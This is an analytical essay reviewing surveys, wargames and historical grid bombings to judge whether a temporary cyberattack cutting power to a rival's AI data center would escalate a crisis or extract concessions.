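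An attacker therefore can't count on being judged by its limited aims. An outage at a large data center could cost billions without killing anyone, and explaining the attack's purpose might not soften the public's reaction much. Governments may care more about purpose than the public does. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) notes that the United States imposed sanctions on North Korea for hacking Sony's film studio partly because the attack was meant to intimidate artists.

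*Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) reviewed earlier surveys and found the same general pattern. People supported retaliation for cyberattacks that caused casualties, but preferred restraint after election interference. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021), one of the studies behind the casualty finding, covered several countries, so the pattern is probably not just American.

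Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) also describes a survey in which support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker's identity fell. The 2,025 respondents chose between pairs of scenarios. For example, intelligence agencies might be 70% sure that China had attacked the United States in one, and 40% sure that Britain had in the other. An attacker who wants a concession has to give up the protection of this doubt, because the victim cannot negotiate without knowing who cut the power.

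Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, studied responses to attacks that a state can deny even though everyone can trace them. They surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet read about an armed or cyber attack in Somalia that caused four American and eight Somali casualties. The attacker was Iran's army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. The cadets were more likely to escalate after the deniable attacks, but they chose less intense responses.

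The first result may partly reflect how the researchers measured escalation. They counted a response as escalatory if it moved from a covert method or actor to an overt one, such as answering a hack with an airstrike. In an open attack by Iran's army, both the method and the actor were already overt, which left little or no room to escalate. The second result is easier to apply to a power cut. It suggests that a government that hacks a data center and then denies it should expect retaliation, though probably short of a major strike.

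None of these surveys shows what leaders would do under pressure. *Wargames as Data* (2023) points out that survey experiments are short, that respondents tend to give answers that reflect their ideals, and that no opponent responds to their choices.

### Wargames and simulations

Wargames make players face an opponent's reaction, though some do this better than others. Fischerkeller summarizes Schneider's analysis of crisis games played at the US Naval War College from 2011 to 2016 by 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. In five of the six games, players launched cyberattacks only after they had begun conventional attacks. They said they had held back because they feared a cyberattack could "lead to nuclear war".

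Kreps and Schneider write, however, that when American decision-makers in crisis wargames were the victims of a cyberattack, they were more likely to ignore it, whatever its size, than to answer it with military force. They may be describing the same games. If so, players expected their opponents to be angrier about a cyberattack than they were themselves, which would mean attackers overestimate the risk of retaliation. But the players all worked for one side, and their opponents might really have reacted differently.

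The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes simulations in which some players acted as leaders in Beijing. These players tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments before considering a cyberattack. In a related survey of 800 people, 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred an escalatory offensive action.

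The political scientists Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano drew a stronger conclusion from research of this kind. In the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019), they argued that cyber operations had tended to give great powers a way out of confrontations. In another study, quoted by The Washington Post, they concluded that cyberattacks "do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them".

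Fischerkeller objects that their experiment could not show that cyberattacks calm a crisis. The participants said whether they wanted to escalate before they saw any options, and the researchers had labeled some of the cyber options as de-escalatory. The experiment therefore showed what people who already wanted to calm things down would choose, but not how an opponent would interpret that choice. He also found that none of the real disputes in their data on cyber conflict included a crisis, meaning a moment when leaders thought war was likely and time was short. This is a serious problem for anyone planning to black out a data center during a confrontation over Taiwan.

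*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the largest of these wargames, which tested how fear of hacking affects the nuclear decisions of 580 players. Uncertainty about their own vulnerability gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger was overconfidence in their ability to hack the other side, which encouraged more aggressive attacks on its forces. A planner who is confident that an outage will stay small is making a similar mistake.

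### Why a temporary attack might calm a crisis

Erica Lonergan of Columbia University offers the fullest argument that temporary attacks can reduce the risk of war. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis*, written in early 2024, she calls such attacks "accommodative signals", meaning that they show some resolve and offer some reassurance. A leader who has to respond to a provocation can claim to have acted. The other side suffers limited harm and no direct deaths, and because its public sees little, it can leave the attack unanswered.

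Lonergan's example is from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American drone. President Trump approved airstrikes, then called them off after hearing that they might kill 150 people. The press soon reported that the United States had hacked a database that Iran used to target oil tankers, and the crisis did not escalate. Lonergan calls the comparison with 2024 illustrative but imperfect, and nobody knows how Iran would have responded to a different measure.

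A blackout at a data center shares only some of these features. It might kill nobody directly, but customers would notice the outage, and a large AI company would struggle to hide it from investors. Lonergan also distinguishes attacks on government or military systems from attacks on civilian infrastructure, and says the latter would set a precedent Washington would not want others to follow.

The features that make a cyberattack reassuring also make it a weak form of pressure, as Lonergan acknowledges. A victim that can absorb the attack quietly can usually also ignore the demand that came with it. An attacker could gain leverage by making the outage longer or more public, but the attack would then be less reassuring.

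Fischerkeller thinks that in a crisis, a reversible attack can be worse than useless. He draws on Schelling's idea that the advantage goes to the side that leaves its opponent the last clear chance to avoid disaster. A reversible attack leaves that chance with the attacker, who can still undo it. The opponent may take this as a sign of weak commitment and push harder. Fischerkeller thinks China would be especially likely to see it that way, because its leaders believe the United States is in decline.

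His argument is persuasive if the attacker can do nothing beyond the reversible attack, but less so if the attacker has also made a believable threat to do something worse. The outage then gives the victim a limited experience of the threatened harm, and the victim still has to decide whether to risk the rest. NATO was in roughly that position over Serbia in May 1999, but the first blackouts did not make Milosevic concede, so the example gives only limited support to either side.

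Timing helps reconcile the two views. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that cyberattacks release pressure in calm periods, because governments find temporary, bloodless attacks less threatening, but that in an acute crisis they tempt each side to strike early and may bring on war. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, report that earlier studies found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, and that scholars usually explain this by noting that most of the attacks did little damage. A power cut that stopped a leading AI project would be a much larger event than most of the attacks in those studies.

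The risk of escalation also depends on the kind of target. *The Link between Cyberspace and Conflict*, a chapter in a book by Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan, argues that this risk is greatest when a cyber operation affects a country's ability to fight. The chapter presents this as a hypothetical argument about events that have not happened. By this standard, cutting power to a site that trains a commercial chatbot should carry a fairly low risk. But the MAIM proposal justifies such a cut by assuming that advanced AI could decide who dominates militarily. A government that shared this belief would see its leading AI site as part of its fighting power, which would make its response more dangerous.

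### Griffith's comparison of bombed grids

American leaders have tried several times to coerce governments by destroying power plants, and Griffith's 1994 study compared the results. None of these attacks was meant to be brief, so they test the more general question of how much losing electricity influences a government.

| War | Electricity lost | Main purpose | Result, according to Griffith |
|---|---|---|---|
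| North Korea, 1952 | 90% | Obtain an armistice | No agreement for over a year |
| North Vietnam, 1967 | 85% | End support for the insurgency in the South | No change in policy |
| North Vietnam, 1972 | Almost 90% | Obtain a peace agreement | Agreement followed, but the influence of the power loss is unclear |
| Iraq, 1991 | Over 90% | Paralyze the leadership | Perhaps temporary confusion |

The 1952 attack on North Korea is the closest to limited coercion. Peace talks had begun in July 1951, and the United Nations forces were no longer trying to conquer the North. American officers wanted a way to make delaying the talks more damaging to the North. In four days starting on June 23, aircraft destroyed 11 of 13 generating facilities, and the whole country lost power for two weeks. The blackout stopped irrigation pumps, rice mills and small workshops that made war supplies.

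The damage also reached Manchuria, in northeastern China, which had imported electricity from the Suiho plant. Griffith writes that hurting China was an unstated reason for the attack. Manchuria lost 23% of the electricity it needed for the year, and 30 of its 51 important industries missed their production quotas. In 1950, American commanders had stopped attacking North Korean power plants partly because they feared provoking China. By 1952, Chinese troops were already fighting in Korea, so the risk of provoking China was smaller.

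China and the Soviet Union sent technicians to repair the plants. North Korea staggered work shifts, bought small generators and kept importing most of its weapons. The main political trouble was among America's allies. The British press and the Labour Party protested that nobody had consulted Britain and that the bombing could end the peace talks. Members of the US Congress asked why the plants had not been bombed earlier. Griffith thinks these reactions probably confused the communist leaders about what the allies wanted.

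North Vietnam adapted in much the same way, with some 2,000 portable generators and more aid from China and the Soviet Union. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told President Johnson in May 1967 that "electric lights are in no sense essential to the Communist war effort".

These countries used very little electricity by today's standards. Before the bombing of December 1972, North Vietnam had 115 megawatts of working capacity, less than a tenth of the demand that data centers in Northern Virginia dropped from the grid one evening in 2024. A country whose banks and government offices run on cloud computing would suffer more from a blackout. But that would not necessarily make determined leaders with their own generators concede more.

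Griffith's comparison is more favorable to using blackouts to slow a rival than to using them to extract concessions. A training run needs continuous power, as does war production, the one target he thought worth attacking this way. But a developer that can rent computers from an ally has the kind of outside help that he thought defeated such attacks. He also had a long war in mind, which is very different from a single short outage.

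### Notice, deadlines, shared supply and repair

Apparently no experiment has tested how people would respond to an attacker who promised to restore the power. The following measures might make such a promise believable, but the evidence for them is indirect.

Advance notice would give hospitals time to fuel their generators, but it would also let the data center's owner fuel its own or move the work elsewhere, so the outage might not stop any of that work. In early 2024, U.S. officials told NBC News that the response to Iran would include cyber operations, which Lonergan thinks was the first known U.S. warning of an impending cyberattack. The officials did not name the target, because doing so could have let Iran protect it.

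A private message delivered as the power goes off would avoid most of that problem. In it, the attacker could identify itself, state its demand and list what it will not attack. The message would come too late to help the hospitals, but leaders would have it before they chose a response. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* cites a report by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board that recommends a similar "quiet punishment", which the adversary's leaders would know about but would not be forced to respond to in public. The victim can help by keeping quiet, as Syria did after Israel bombed its unfinished reactor in 2007.

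If the attacker said when the power would return, the victim's engineers could plan and its leaders would have a reason to wait. Only an attacker who controls the switches can keep to a stated time, and even then a fault could prolong the outage. If an attacker announced a ten-hour outage and a fire turned it into thirty days, as at Nasiriyah, the victim would probably think the announcement had been a trick. A fixed end date also suits a one-time warning better than a bargain, because a victim that can get its power back by waiting has less reason to meet a demand.

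Sparing the shared supply is the most convincing of these measures, because the victim's government can see for itself within minutes whether the nearby town still has lights. The Americans did the opposite in 1952, when they attacked a shared supply partly to harm Manchuria.

An attacker may not be able to avoid harming the neighbors, though. Fischerkeller gives the example of an attack on the computers that control a small local grid, where the damage could spread much farther than planned if that grid is connected to a larger one. When a data center suddenly stops drawing power, the surge can also disturb everyone else's supply. Keeping the town's power on would not help people whose payments or medical monitoring ran on the computers that stopped, or customers who lost their only copy of some data, as some Amazon customers did.

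An attacker can easily offer to help with repairs, but few governments would let technicians from the country that had just attacked them into a leading AI site, where they could spy or plant something more damaging. A neutral company could do the work instead, and the attacker could show that it was serious by buying spare transformers and storing them in a third country before the attack. That would be expensive during a shortage and might reveal the plan. An offer that depends on concessions would look more like a ransom. In Iraq, Colonel Warden's idea of trading repairs for Saddam's compliance was at least partly a way to gain leverage.

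These measures also conflict. A public promise is harder for the attacker to break, but it makes it harder for the victim to stay quiet. An attacker that mainly wants to reassure should probably send a private message, keep the outage short and spare the neighbors, but it would then exert little pressure.

### What the evidence cannot show about nuclear-armed rivals

Fischerkeller wrote in 2021 that there was no experience of cyber operations during a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals. The wars in which attackers cut power do not provide that experience either. North Korea, North Vietnam, Iraq and Serbia had no nuclear weapons when the United States attacked their grids, and neither did Ukraine when Russia attacked its grid. In 2026 Ukraine blacked out parts of nuclear-armed Russia, but the two countries had been at war for years, and Ukraine could not threaten nuclear retaliation.

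Ukraine has also attacked Russian targets far more sensitive than a substation. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026), a paper from the peace research institute SIPRI, describes the June 2025 drone attack that disabled Russian bombers, including an estimated 10 to 13 that could carry nuclear weapons. Some Russian military bloggers called for a nuclear response, but officials did not. So a nuclear power can hold back after a serious provocation, though the United States or China might not react the same way to losing an AI project.

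The surveys have a similar limit. Most of the respondents were American, and they were members of the public or cadets, not leaders deciding whether a missile attack was coming. The players who represented Beijing in the simulations were guessing how China's government thinks. It would be hard to run the same experiments on the officials who would make these decisions in Washington, Beijing or Moscow, and their answers might be secret.

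Wan also warns that the two sides may judge the same act differently because they have no shared experience of such acts. Even parts of the same government may disagree. After a blackout at an AI campus, an economics ministry might count the lost revenue while the armed forces checked whether a radar station on the same grid had lost power. If it had, they might suspect that the strike on the data center was cover for an attack on the country's warning systems.

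A government can also stop tolerating outages if they recur. Wan notes that small incidents may build up until a government treats them as a use of force, especially if they affect critical infrastructure. The surveys and most of the wargames covered a single attack or crisis, so they cannot show whether a government that ignored the first short outage would also ignore the fifth.
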